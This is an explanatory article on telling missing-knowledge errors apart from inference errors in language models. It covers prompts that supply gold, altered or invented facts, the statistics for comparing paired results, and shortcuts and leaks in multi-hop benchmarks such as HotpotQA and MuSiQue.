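# Finding inference errors in language models by supplying correct or altered facts in the prompt

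## The question the test answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many facts from the text they are trained on. They store these facts in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the stored facts are called the model's parametric memory. This memory is separate from the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model. When a model gets a factual question wrong, its memory may have lacked a fact, or it may have had every fact it needed and drawn the wrong conclusion. Both failures can produce the same wrong answer. One way to tell them apart is to put the facts into the prompt, ask again, and see whether the error goes away.

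### One wrong answer, several causes

Answering the question "On which continent is the country whose capital is Nairobi?" takes two facts, that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya and that Kenya is in Africa, and one inference that joins them. This is a small example of a multi-hop question, which requires combining two or more facts in steps, each depending on the answer to the previous one.

Definitions of multi-hop reasoning vary a little. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a large set of multi-hop questions, uses the term when a system has to use information from more than one document. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) also counts one hop per document. By that standard, the Nairobi question might have only one hop, since a single encyclopedia article on the city probably mentions both Kenya and Africa. Counting one hop per fact instead avoids this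 problem.

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) treat each fact as a triple of a thing, a relation and another thing. The facts $(e_1, r_1, b)$ and $(b, r_2, e_2)$ together imply $(e_1, r_1, r_2, e_2)$. Here $e_1$ is Nairobi, $r_1$ is "is the capital of", $b$ is Kenya, $r_2$ is "is on the continent of" and $e_2$ is Africa. Kenya, which appears in both facts but not in the question, is the "bridge entity".

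Suppose a model answers "Asia". It may have learned nothing about Nairobi in training and guessed. It may have learned the fact, and produce it when asked directly, but have failed to recall it while answering a longer question. It may have learned a false fact, such as that Nairobi is the capital of Sri Lanka, from which "Asia" correctly follows. Or it may have had both facts, that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya and that Kenya is in Africa, and still answered wrongly. The answer "Asia" doesn't distinguish between these cases. "Kenya" would be slightly more informative, since it suggests that the model took the first step and stopped, but the answer alone can't confirm this.

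Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, run into the same difficulty with models that search the web, where a wrong answer "may reflect missing evidence, faulty reasoning, or both". Both can apply because a model that lacks a fact may also be unable to use it when given it. Hu and colleagues set aside cases in which the answer key is out of date and the model is not at fault.

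An inference error here is a wrong conclusion that a model draws from facts it has and is using. The model with the false fact about Sri Lanka doesn't make an inference error, because it reasons correctly from that fact. A model that has the right fact in its weights but doesn't use it to answer the question doesn't make one either.

### Why the difference matters

Missing facts and inference errors need different remedies. Developers can supply a missing fact by connecting the model to a search tool or by updating the model, for instance through knowledge editing, which changes the stored fact directly in the weights. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" A model that still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister goes wrong at the first step, and supplying the current fact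 at least addresses that error. It doesn't help a model that has the right prime minister and spouse but combines the steps incorrectly. Developers who look only at accuracy could spend a lot of money on better retrieval for a model whose errors come from inference.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An error in these steps, such as "Nairobi is the capital of Sri Lanka", is useful evidence about the cause of a wrong answer, but the written steps need not be the ones that produced it. Yadav and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that models often give explanations that do not reflect their true reasoning path, and that these explanations are frequently rationalisations after the fact.

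Models can also take steps that don't appear in their text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article on the work, the model determined internally that Dallas is in Texas and then predicted "Austin". Its output alone would not have revealed the middle step.

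### The same question in four forms

Supplying facts avoids some of these problems, because the experimenter changes the information available to the model and observes its answer. The Nairobi question can take four forms. In the last, the experimenter also changes the question to one about the country whose capital is Brelund.

| Form | Facts in the prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Africa |
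| Gold facts | Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. Kenya is in Africa. | Africa |
| Altered premise | Nairobi is the capital of Peru. | South America |
| Invented names | Brelund is the capital of Tavosk. Tavosk is in Ormeria. | Ormeria |

In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question and must rely on parametric memory. This rules out help from the prompt but little else. A wrong answer doesn't show what caused the error. Even a right answer may come from a shortcut, which is a route to the answer that skips the reasoning steps the question's author meant to require. For example, "Nairobi" and "Africa" appear together in a huge amount of text, so a model can connect them without using the fact that Nairobi is in Kenya.

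Some questions are much harder to answer with a shortcut. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. The Nairobi question is easier to shortcut, and so, probably, are many questions of the same form, such as the prompt in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) about the national anthem of the country whose capital is Zagreb.

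The gold-fact condition adds the gold facts to the prompt. These are the true facts that the question requires, which the test's makers have verified. The condition is meant to rule out a missing fact as the cause of an error. If the model still answers "Asia" when both sentences are in the prompt, that is a residual error. Comparing the number of residual errors with the closed-book total gives a first, rough division of the failures into those caused by missing facts and those with other causes.

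However, a residual error may not be an inference error, because the model may have ignored the supplied sentences and answered from memory, or misread the question. The test must therefore also consider fact use, meaning that the model found a supplied fact and reasoned from it to a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is correct. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish failing to integrate new facts from reasoning badly after integrating them. Right answers are also ambiguous, because the shortcut from "Nairobi" still leads to "Africa", and the model can now copy "Africa" from the prompt.

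Changing a fact makes that shortcut fail. "Nairobi is the capital of Peru" is a counterfactual premise, a deliberately false statement in the prompt that the model should treat as true when answering. The question asks where the country is, and the country is now Peru, so the right answer is South America even if the city itself hasn't moved. "Africa" is now the memory answer, meaning the answer that is right in the real world but wrong under the premise. This form of the question is meant to rule out a remembered link between Nairobi and Africa as the source of a right answer.

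The altered-fact condition also demands more of the model than the gold-fact condition does. Yamin and colleagues explain why with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to override one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and retrieve another, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In the Nairobi version, it must set aside Kenya and recall which continent Peru is in. Unless the prompt also supplies that continent, a wrong answer could again be due to a missing fact.

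An altered premise can also create a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between a fact in the prompt and the model's parametric memory. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) treats this conflict as the main difficulty with premises that contradict established facts. But a conflict depends on what the model remembers, not on whether the premise is true. Feng and colleagues, for example, study true updates that contradict outdated memories. Similarly, a model that had wrongly learned that Nairobi is the capital of Tanzania would encounter a conflict in the gold-fact condition, where every supplied sentence is true. If it had instead learned that Nairobi is the capital of Peru, the false premise would cause no conflict.

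Because of such conflicts, an answer of "Africa" under the Peru premise has at least two possible explanations. The model may have gone directly from the city to the continent, or it may have placed the city in Kenya and reasoned correctly from there. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) describes cases of the second kind, in which the prompt contained an altered fact but the model supplied the true one and followed it to the original answer. These are not inference errors, because the model's only mistake was to use a different fact from the one in the prompt.

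Invented names are meant to rule out the influence of memory. Brelund, Tavosk and Ormeria do not exist, so memory can neither supply the answer nor contradict the prompt. A copy of a task that uses invented names and numbers but keeps the same reasoning steps is called a fictitious counterpart. If a model answers "Ormeria" here but "Africa" under the Peru premise, we might suspect that the conflict with memory caused the second answer, since the model seems able to join two facts when memory doesn't contradict them. But the first answer doesn't establish that ability, because in an example this small Ormeria is the only continent in the prompt, and a model could pick it out without using the fact about Brelund.

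It also matters whether the model gets the invented facts from the prompt or from training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts for much the same purpose, to rule out memorization and shortcuts as explanations of success, but teaches them to the models through additional training. Failed recall is then a possible cause of error again, because the model has to retrieve the facts from its parameters instead of reading them in the prompt.

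### Where the method comes from

Makers of question answering datasets reported scores with the right evidence supplied well before today's chatbots. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) ran "oracle" experiments that gave the model the science fact behind each question and, in one version, also the second fact the question writer had in mind. Yang and colleagues normally mixed the two paragraphs behind each question with eight distractors, which were on topic but not needed for the answer. For comparison, they also ran their model on the two paragraphs alone and on just the sentences that support the answer. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) also supplied the correct ("gold") paragraphs, and in some runs added a breakdown of the question into steps.

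Those experiments mostly measured how much of a dataset's difficulty came from finding the evidence. Hu and colleagues use the same method to diagnose individual failures. They rerun the model on the gold evidence alone, and if it still fails, they attribute the failure to interpretation. If it succeeds, they run it again with the other retrieved documents included and attribute any failure to distraction.

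## Comparing conditions to divide up the errors

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 multi-hop questions correctly closed-book, and 85 of the same questions correctly with the gold facts in the prompt. From the totals alone, a tester might conclude that the facts added 45 correct answers and that the inference errors are among the 15 questions the model still gets wrong. To learn more, the tester has to check which answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

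### Counting question by question

| | Right with gold facts | Wrong with gold facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong closed-book | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Supplying the gold facts corrected 47 of the 60 closed-book errors (78%) and left 13. The other two residual errors are new ones, on questions the model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly when given the facts. The net gain is therefore 47 minus 2, or 45.

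The two scores alone don't show how many errors were repaired, persistent or new. A model could also go from 40 to 85 if the facts repaired 45 errors and caused none, leaving 15 persistent errors. Or the facts could repair all 60 closed-book errors and cause 15 new ones. If all 15 remaining errors are persistent, the model may be unable to do those questions. If all 15 are new, the model answered those questions correctly without the facts, and the tester should suspect that something about the longer prompt caused the errors.

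Changes in opposite directions cancel out in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares models before and after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though the models started with more right answers, because the wrong answers were more likely to change.

Published tests often report only the difference between averages. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a benchmark built from recent theoretical papers, tests models on each question in four conditions: alone, with a list of the gold concepts, with relevant documents, and with those documents plus distractors. Across 14 models, the average score is 75.4% with the concepts and 55.9% without them, a gap of 19.5 points that the paper calls "knowledge loss". Like the 45 above, this is a net figure, so some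 answers may have got worse. Extra text did hurt some models in that benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2% on the questions alone and 53.7% with the full set of documents.

To keep the two kinds of change apart, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) first splits the questions by whether the model's initial answer was right. Of the 60 initially wrong answers, 47 became right when the model saw relevant evidence.

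### A simple model of the two scores

A simple way to analyse the two scores is to treat each as the product of two chances. If $c$ is the closed-book accuracy and $g$ the accuracy with gold facts, then

$$c = a \times r, \qquad g = u \times r$$

where $a$ is the chance that memory yields all the facts, $u$ is the chance that the model uses the supplied facts, and $r$ is the chance that the inference then succeeds.

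In the example, $g$ is 0.85. If the model always uses the facts, $u$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.85. If it uses them 95% of the time, $r$ is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89. Since $u$ can't be more than 1, $r$ can't be less than $g$. The residual error rate, here 15%, is therefore an upper bound on the rate of inference failure. The true rate also depends on $u$, which has to be estimated with separate checks.

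Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, use bounds in a similar way to study search. They let a system search a whole collection of company filings, then only the correct filing, then only the correct pages. Each restriction removes one way of failing, so any remaining errors must have another cause.

The formulas also give a rough division of the 60 closed-book errors. If $u$ is 1, then $a$ is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, so the model fails to recall at least one of the facts on 53 questions. On 45 of these, it would have drawn the right conclusion if it had had the facts. On the other 8, it would have drawn the wrong one anyway. On 7 more questions, the model recalls all the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. The 8 questions with both problems are the overlap that Hu and colleagues noted, and closed-book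 testing alone can't distinguish them from the 45.

Here $a$ refers to recall while the model is answering the whole question. Asking about each fact separately and multiplying the scores would overestimate it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers each single-fact question correctly but fails the combined one, apparently because the combined question doesn't sufficiently activate the later facts.

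### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that recall and inference are independent, that the model doesn't guess, and that the right answer doesn't leak through the prompt or a shortcut.

Independence matters because both formulas use the same $r$. When a topic is obscure, the facts may be hard to recall and also hard to reason about. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are easy, with $a$ at 0.8 and $r$ at 1, while the other 50 are hard, with $a$ at 0 and $r$ at 0.7. The scores are again 40 and 85, but the formulas give 0.47 for $a$, when its average is 0.40. The estimate of $r$ from the gold-fact condition is unaffected because it doesn't use $a$.

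The value of $r$ could also differ between conditions on the same question. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding on the steps (planning) and carrying them out (execution) as separate abilities, and supplies the plan as well as the knowledge to measure execution alone. A tester who lists the gold facts in order also supplies part of a plan, perhaps unintentionally, because the order hints at which steps to take. In that case, inference is easier with the gold facts than closed-book, and the residual errors understate how often the model would fail without the hint.

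Guessing does more damage to the upper bound. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that fails at some point can still pick the right answer a quarter of the time. The gold-fact formula then becomes

$$g = ur + 0.25\,(1 - ur)$$

and a score of 0.85 implies that $ur$ is 0.80. Inference could now be failing on 20% of questions, more than the residual error rate of 15%. The effect on the closed-book side is larger. A score of 0.40 implies that $ar$ is only 0.20, so if $u$ is 1, $a$ falls from 0.47 to 0.25.

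Leaks work in the same direction. If the model copied 10 of its 85 right answers from the prompt and would otherwise have failed the inference on them, $r$ is 0.75 and the model fails the inference on a quarter of the questions. The reviewers for *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* check that no document contains the answer, either verbatim or in a form from which a model could directly recover it. Closed-book shortcuts are also a kind of leak, and they make $a$ look higher than it is.

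So 15% is an upper bound only if the model reached its right answers by the intended route. Mistakes in the answer key that make right answers look like errors are less of a problem, because the bound still holds, though it is looser.

### Small errors compound over several steps

A model with a residual error rate of 15% may still be fairly reliable at each inference step. If a question has four steps and the model gets each right 96% of the time, it gets all four right about 85% of the time ($0.96^4 \approx 0.85$). For a question with two steps, 85% would mean about 92% per step. Residual error rates from tests with different numbers of steps therefore aren't directly comparable.

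*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general rule that if each of $N$ steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a right answer is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This assumes that failures are independent and that the answer is right only if every step is right. Sinha and colleagues use an equivalent calculation to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%. That number is about 17 when each step is 96% accurate and about 69 when each is 99% accurate.

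*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the argument to multi-hop questions and calls answering in a single pass "fundamentally untenable" for complex reasoning. This seems too strong for questions with few steps. A model with 96% accuracy per step still answers about 85% or more of two- to four-step questions correctly.

Real models also don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At every turn the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan. Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

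The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the decline. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the conversation history, the less accurate later turns became. Accuracy also fell with an error-free history, but by less. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect of earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode carried out over 2,100 steps in a single turn. Most multi-hop questions need far fewer steps, so the decline probably matters less for them.

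Errors can also cluster in one kind of step. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), 78.6% of the errors on a 50-hop task came from recalling the wrong name. An average error rate of 4% per step could mean that every step is slightly unreliable, or that three steps are nearly perfect and one fails 15% of the time. A model that looks up the wrong number but adds it correctly has made an error in using a supplied fact rather than in inference.

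### Separating real changes from noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model solves a question half the time in both conditions, the facts make no difference to its accuracy on that question. But a tester who runs each condition once still has a one in four chance of seeing a wrong answer closed-book and a right one with the facts, which makes the question look "repaired". The question is just as likely to look like a persistent error, or like a new one.

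The counts in the table at the start could be due in good part to this. Suppose every question had a 40% chance of success closed-book and an 85% chance with the facts. On average, 34 would be right both times, 51 repaired, 9 persistent and 6 new. Suppose instead that inference on a given question either always works or always fails, and that the model always uses the facts. Then 40 would be right both times, 45 repaired, 15 persistent and none new. The invented counts of 38, 47, 13 and 2 lie between the two. So 13 persistent errors on single runs don't necessarily mean that there are 13 questions the model can't do.

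Repeated runs greatly reduce the effect of chance. With five runs per condition, a question the model gets right half the time in either condition has about a one in a thousand chance of failing all five closed-book runs and passing all five gold-fact runs. For overall scores, Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

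Miller advises testers not to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it. At temperature zero, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. In this test, a slight preference for one answer would then look like a firm repair or a firm failure.

The way testers choose questions can make the noise worse. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* keeps a question only if a screening model fails it three times without the gold concepts. A question the model solves half the time would pass this screen one time in eight. The annotators also normally require three attempts with the concepts to include at least one success and one failure, which favours questions with unstable results. The benchmark runs each model only twice per condition. The tested models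 still average 55.9% without the concepts, but noise is only part of the reason, because most of them differ from the screening models.

It also helps to repeat the closed-book condition unchanged and count how many answers flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) made this kind of comparison for multiple-choice questions. For all but one of the models compared, reordering the options did not clearly change answers more often than repeating the prompt did. Without the repeats, one could easily have attributed all of the changes to the order of the options.

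Repeating the same prompt doesn't measure the effect of adding text, however. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. Average scores usually changed little, but some questions became much harder and others much easier. To allow for chance, the researchers compared two samples drawn from the answers given without added text, and subtracted the apparent change between them from the change they measured with added text.

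In one case even the average changed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running with minimal reasoning, scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the prompt included text that contained no information. A tester who saw the same gain after adding gold facts would probably have attributed it to the facts. Testers can control for this by adding a third condition with irrelevant text of the same length as the facts. A few gold facts are much shorter than 10,000 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues found that as few as 10 tokens of made-up words could change some answers.

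### Tests for paired results

Because both conditions use the same questions, a tester can use McNemar's test to compare right-or-wrong results question by question. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes the procedure and uses it to compare two language models on Yiddish text. The tester counts the items that changed in each direction, ignores those that didn't change, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For 47 repairs and 2 new errors, that is about four times in a trillion. If a tester compared the gold facts with irrelevant text and found 8 changes in favour of the facts and 3 against, a coin would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so the evidence for a difference would be weak.

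McNemar's test shows whether accuracy changed, but it doesn't use the 13 persistent errors, which are the most relevant to inference. For these, the tester needs the uncertainty in the residual error rate, which is large with 100 questions. By the usual formula for a proportion, a residual error rate of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%.

With repeated runs, the tester can average the results for each question in each condition and analyse the differences between conditions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between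 2 and 4. Comparing one model under two prompts should benefit in much the same way, though Wang's figures are for pairs of models.

These methods assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Ten questions may draw on the same document, or all need the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. If the model misreads the sentence stating that fact, that single mistake could cause ten residual errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

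In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) deal with this by resampling whole documents. Their benchmark has 100 documents with 12 questions each, and 10 fictitious counterparts of every question. For each question, they average the scores on the 10 counterparts and subtract the score on the original. They then draw documents at random, with replacement, keeping all the questions on a document together, and recalculate the average difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which documents were in the set.

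A tester who uses all four forms of a question has six pairs of conditions to compare, and running six tests makes a false positive more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to several sets of scores on the same questions, so that a single test can check for any difference before the tester looks at individual pairs.

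The table below assumes several runs per condition.

| Pattern of results | Evidence about an inference error |
|---|---|
| Usually wrong closed-book, usually right with gold facts | Against one in the gold-fact condition, unless the model guessed or copied the answer. The closed-book error may have come from a missing or unrecalled fact. |
| Usually wrong in both | For one, if the model used the facts and the answer key is right. |
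| Usually right closed-book, usually wrong with gold facts | Weakly for one. The added text may have distracted the model, or its closed-book answer may have come from a shortcut. |
| Usually right in both | Against one, but only weakly if a shortcut or copying could give the answer. |
| Right about half the time in both | Unclear. The inference may be unreliable, or the model may be guessing. |
| Irrelevant text helps as much as gold facts | None either way. The gain doesn't show that the model lacked facts. |
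| Residual errors increase with the number of steps | For errors in individual steps, though some may be failures to use a supplied fact. |

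## Choosing which facts to supply

A tester can supply the gold facts for a question as twenty paragraphs of encyclopedia text or as three short statements. Both count as a gold-fact condition, but the model has much more work to do with the paragraphs. The choice affects how many residual errors appear and which mistakes could have caused them.

### How much help to give

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of about 25,000 multi-hop questions, gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. A tester could supply these facts in at least six ways.

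| Supplied | What the model sees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | Many paragraphs, of which three matter | Missing the right paragraph or following a wrong one, plus everything below |
| Relevant paragraphs | Only the three paragraphs with the facts | Overlooking the fact within its paragraph, plus everything below |
| Single sentences | The sentence that states each fact | Misreading the wording, such as a "he" whose name was in the previous sentence, plus everything below |
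| Bare facts | "Billy Giles, place of death, Belfast" and two more | Choosing the wrong steps, plus everything below |
| Sub-questions as well | "Where did Billy Giles die?" and two more | Getting a step wrong, or not carrying its answer forward |
| Intermediate answers as well | "Belfast" and "Northern Ireland" | Getting the last step wrong |

Unlike the other kinds of help, sub-questions give the model a plan rather than facts. A tester can combine them with any of the first four rows. They can also reveal more than the tester intends. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a sub-question in MuSiQue can use a placeholder to refer to an earlier answer. The second sub-question here therefore amounts to "What part of the UK is [answer 1] located in?", and a tester who replaces the placeholder with "Belfast" also supplies the first answer. The tester has to leave out the last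 intermediate answer because it is the final answer.

Testers often supply whatever facts a benchmark's makers annotated. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes that HotpotQA marks the relevant sentences, while MuSiQue marks only paragraphs but adds sub-questions and intermediate answers. 2WikiMultiHopQA lists the evidence as triples, according to *ConRAG* (2026). The error rates that remain after a model is given the marked sentences in HotpotQA or the marked paragraphs in MuSiQue therefore reflect different amounts of help as well as different questions.

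Bare facts or single sentences are probably the best choice for finding inference errors. A model given whole paragraphs can fail because it didn't find the fact. If it's given sub-questions, it no longer has to work out the steps, which many people would consider part of inference. Where possible, it's better to test the same questions at several of these levels, much as *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* does with concepts and documents. If a model reliably fails with the paragraphs but succeeds with the sentences, it probably had trouble extracting the facts.

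### Whether the facts are sufficient

The supplied facts should entail the answer without any outside knowledge. "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" and "Kenya is in East Africa" leave a gap in the question about Nairobi's continent, because the answer also depends on East Africa being part of Africa. Nearly every model knows that, but other gaps are harder to judge. *ConRAG* describes questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA that merge two relations using one of 28 rules, for example that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. The triples give the two fathers but not the rule, so a tester has to decide whether the rule is a fact to supply or part of the inference under test.

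When a prompt leaves out a fact needed for the answer, a gap in the model's knowledge can look like an inference error. Suppose the tester doesn't state that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. A model that learned this in training can still answer "pound sterling", but one that didn't may fail. The first model would appear to reason better when it has only memorised more facts.

Some benchmark questions come with text that lacks the facts needed to answer them. Yadav and colleagues annotated 1,440 answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and had to discard a quarter of them because the supplied text didn't contain the answer. Trivedi and colleagues checked 50 MuSiQue items, some with a needed fact deliberately removed. One of the researchers judged from the text alone whether each question could be answered, and agreed with the benchmark's label on 45.

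The MuSiQue paper also reports human scores on 125 questions, each answered by three people who were given all the paragraphs. The most common answer scored 78.0 on F1, which measures word overlap with the answer key, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The best of the three answers scored 88.6. Some of the shortfall probably comes from differences in wording, but a model's remaining errors on MuSiQue are likely to include some on questions where careful readers also disagree with the key.

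Since reading every item is slow, researchers also use language models as judges. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), one judge labels the documents as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. (In one version of the prompt in the appendix, the descriptions of the two labels are swapped.) A second judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The abstention category is useful because "I don't know" is a reasonable reply when the facts are insufficient, so a tester shouldn't count it as an inference error.

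Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether the passages found by a search system contained the fact needed to answer each sub-question in MuSiQue. The model was given the passages but not the expected answer. A passage naming Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park*, for example, doesn't contain his place of birth. The search system had found the gold paragraph for 3,275 sub-questions, but the model labeled the fact as missing for 598 of them (18.3%).

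If these gaps were independent, only about two-thirds of two-step questions would have both facts in their gold paragraphs ($0.817^2 \approx 0.67$). That seems low given how well people did with similar material. Either the people filled gaps with guesses and background knowledge, or the judge was too strict. There is some evidence that the judge was too strict. It agreed with human annotators on 184 of 200 examples, and in 12 of the 16 disagreements it rejected passages the humans accepted. The paper's main figure, that 27.3% of all steps have this problem, uses a looser definition of when the system has found a gold paragraph. The 598 steps are about 9% of the total.

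Searching the text for the expected answer takes less compute than using the judge, but it overestimates sufficiency. The search counted 59.8% of steps as having their fact, compared with 49.1% for the judge. For example, "Belfast" could appear in a paragraph about shipbuilding that never mentions Billy Giles.

### Whether every fact is necessary

Each fact in a sufficient set should also be necessary, meaning that the answer no longer follows without it. Otherwise, the set can be a poor test. If the tester adds "Nairobi is one of the largest cities in Africa" to the two facts about Kenya, the set is still sufficient, but a question meant to require two facts now requires only the added one.

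A simple way to check whether a question requires a fact is to remove the fact and see whether people can still answer. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) did this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, using graduate students and 200 HotpotQA questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity. One group saw both gold paragraphs and the eight distractors, and scored 87 F1. Another group saw everything except the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer, and scored 82. So people could answer most of these questions without a paragraph that was supposed to be essential.

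Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, turned the same idea into a test for models. They made three versions of each HotpotQA question, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lack one of them. The model must recognise which versions are sufficient, and gets no credit for its answer unless it labels all three correctly. A model that looks only for a plausible answer will tend to find one in an insufficient version too. MuSiQue has a similar set of paired questions, in which one step is unanswerable because no paragraph contains its answer.

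Removing a fact from the prompt is less informative when the model already knows it. If a model still answers "Africa" without the sentence about Kenya, it may have used a shortcut, or it may have remembered the missing fact and reasoned as intended. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of shortcuts, which also removes paragraphs, unfairly penalises models that know the missing facts. Judges that use only the text can check more reliably whether a fact is necessary. Another option is to replace the fact with an altered one.

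### Leaks and shortcuts

In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the gold evidence almost always contains the answer, which is usually a phrase in one of the paragraphs. Bare facts have the same problem. For example, the last fact about Billy Giles contains the words "pound sterling", which the tester can't remove without removing the fact. Whether the prompt also contains other plausible answers matters more than whether it contains the correct one.

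Min and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question that names a nature reserve in the Congo and asks what the animal it protects used to be called. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph without learning what the reserve protects.

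To see how common this was, they built a model that read each paragraph separately and returned the answer it rated best. It could not combine paragraphs, but it scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, when the best models on the public leaderboard scored about 70. It still scored 52 when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The model could often find the answer just from the type of answer the question called for.

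They then sorted 100 of the linking questions by hand:

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both paragraphs | 27% |
| Solvable from one, because the distractors offer no rival answer | 35% |
| Solvable from part of the question, because the rest is redundant | 26% |
| A single-step question to begin with | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | 4% |

A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures contains redundant information if it also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him.

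Better distractors would fix the 35% of questions whose distractors are too weak, but good ones are hard to find. When Min and colleagues chose new distractors that were especially likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67 to 47. Retraining the model on similar distractors raised its score to 60.

In the gold-fact condition, removing distractors prevents search errors but can also remove every rival answer. If the prompt contains only the three facts about Billy Giles, the pound sterling is the only currency mentioned, just as Ormeria was the only continent in the example with invented names. One solution is to add a few short facts of the same form, such as another person's place of death and the currency used there. The model then has to follow the chain, and with so few facts it should rarely fail to find the right ones.

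Answering from one paragraph is one kind of shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues (2020) define a broader kind, disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles the facts separately and never uses one to choose another. In their example, a question asks which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. The intended method is to find the year, 1947, and then look for the country. But only one fact in the text mentions a country becoming independent at a stated time, so a model can answer "India" without using the date of the Cold War. It can also cite both facts correctly by finding each one separately.

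To measure this, they ran models twice on each question, leaving out a different one of the two supporting paragraphs each time, and kept the more confident answer. If that answer was right, the model could have reached it without having both paragraphs at once. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 72 F1 on HotpotQA, and they attributed only about 18 of those points to reasoning that combined the facts. They attributed about as many points to such reasoning in a much simpler model, so most of XLNet's advantage over that model seemed to come from better shortcuts. The method shows only that a shortcut was available, so XLNet may sometimes have combined the paragraphs anyway when it had both.

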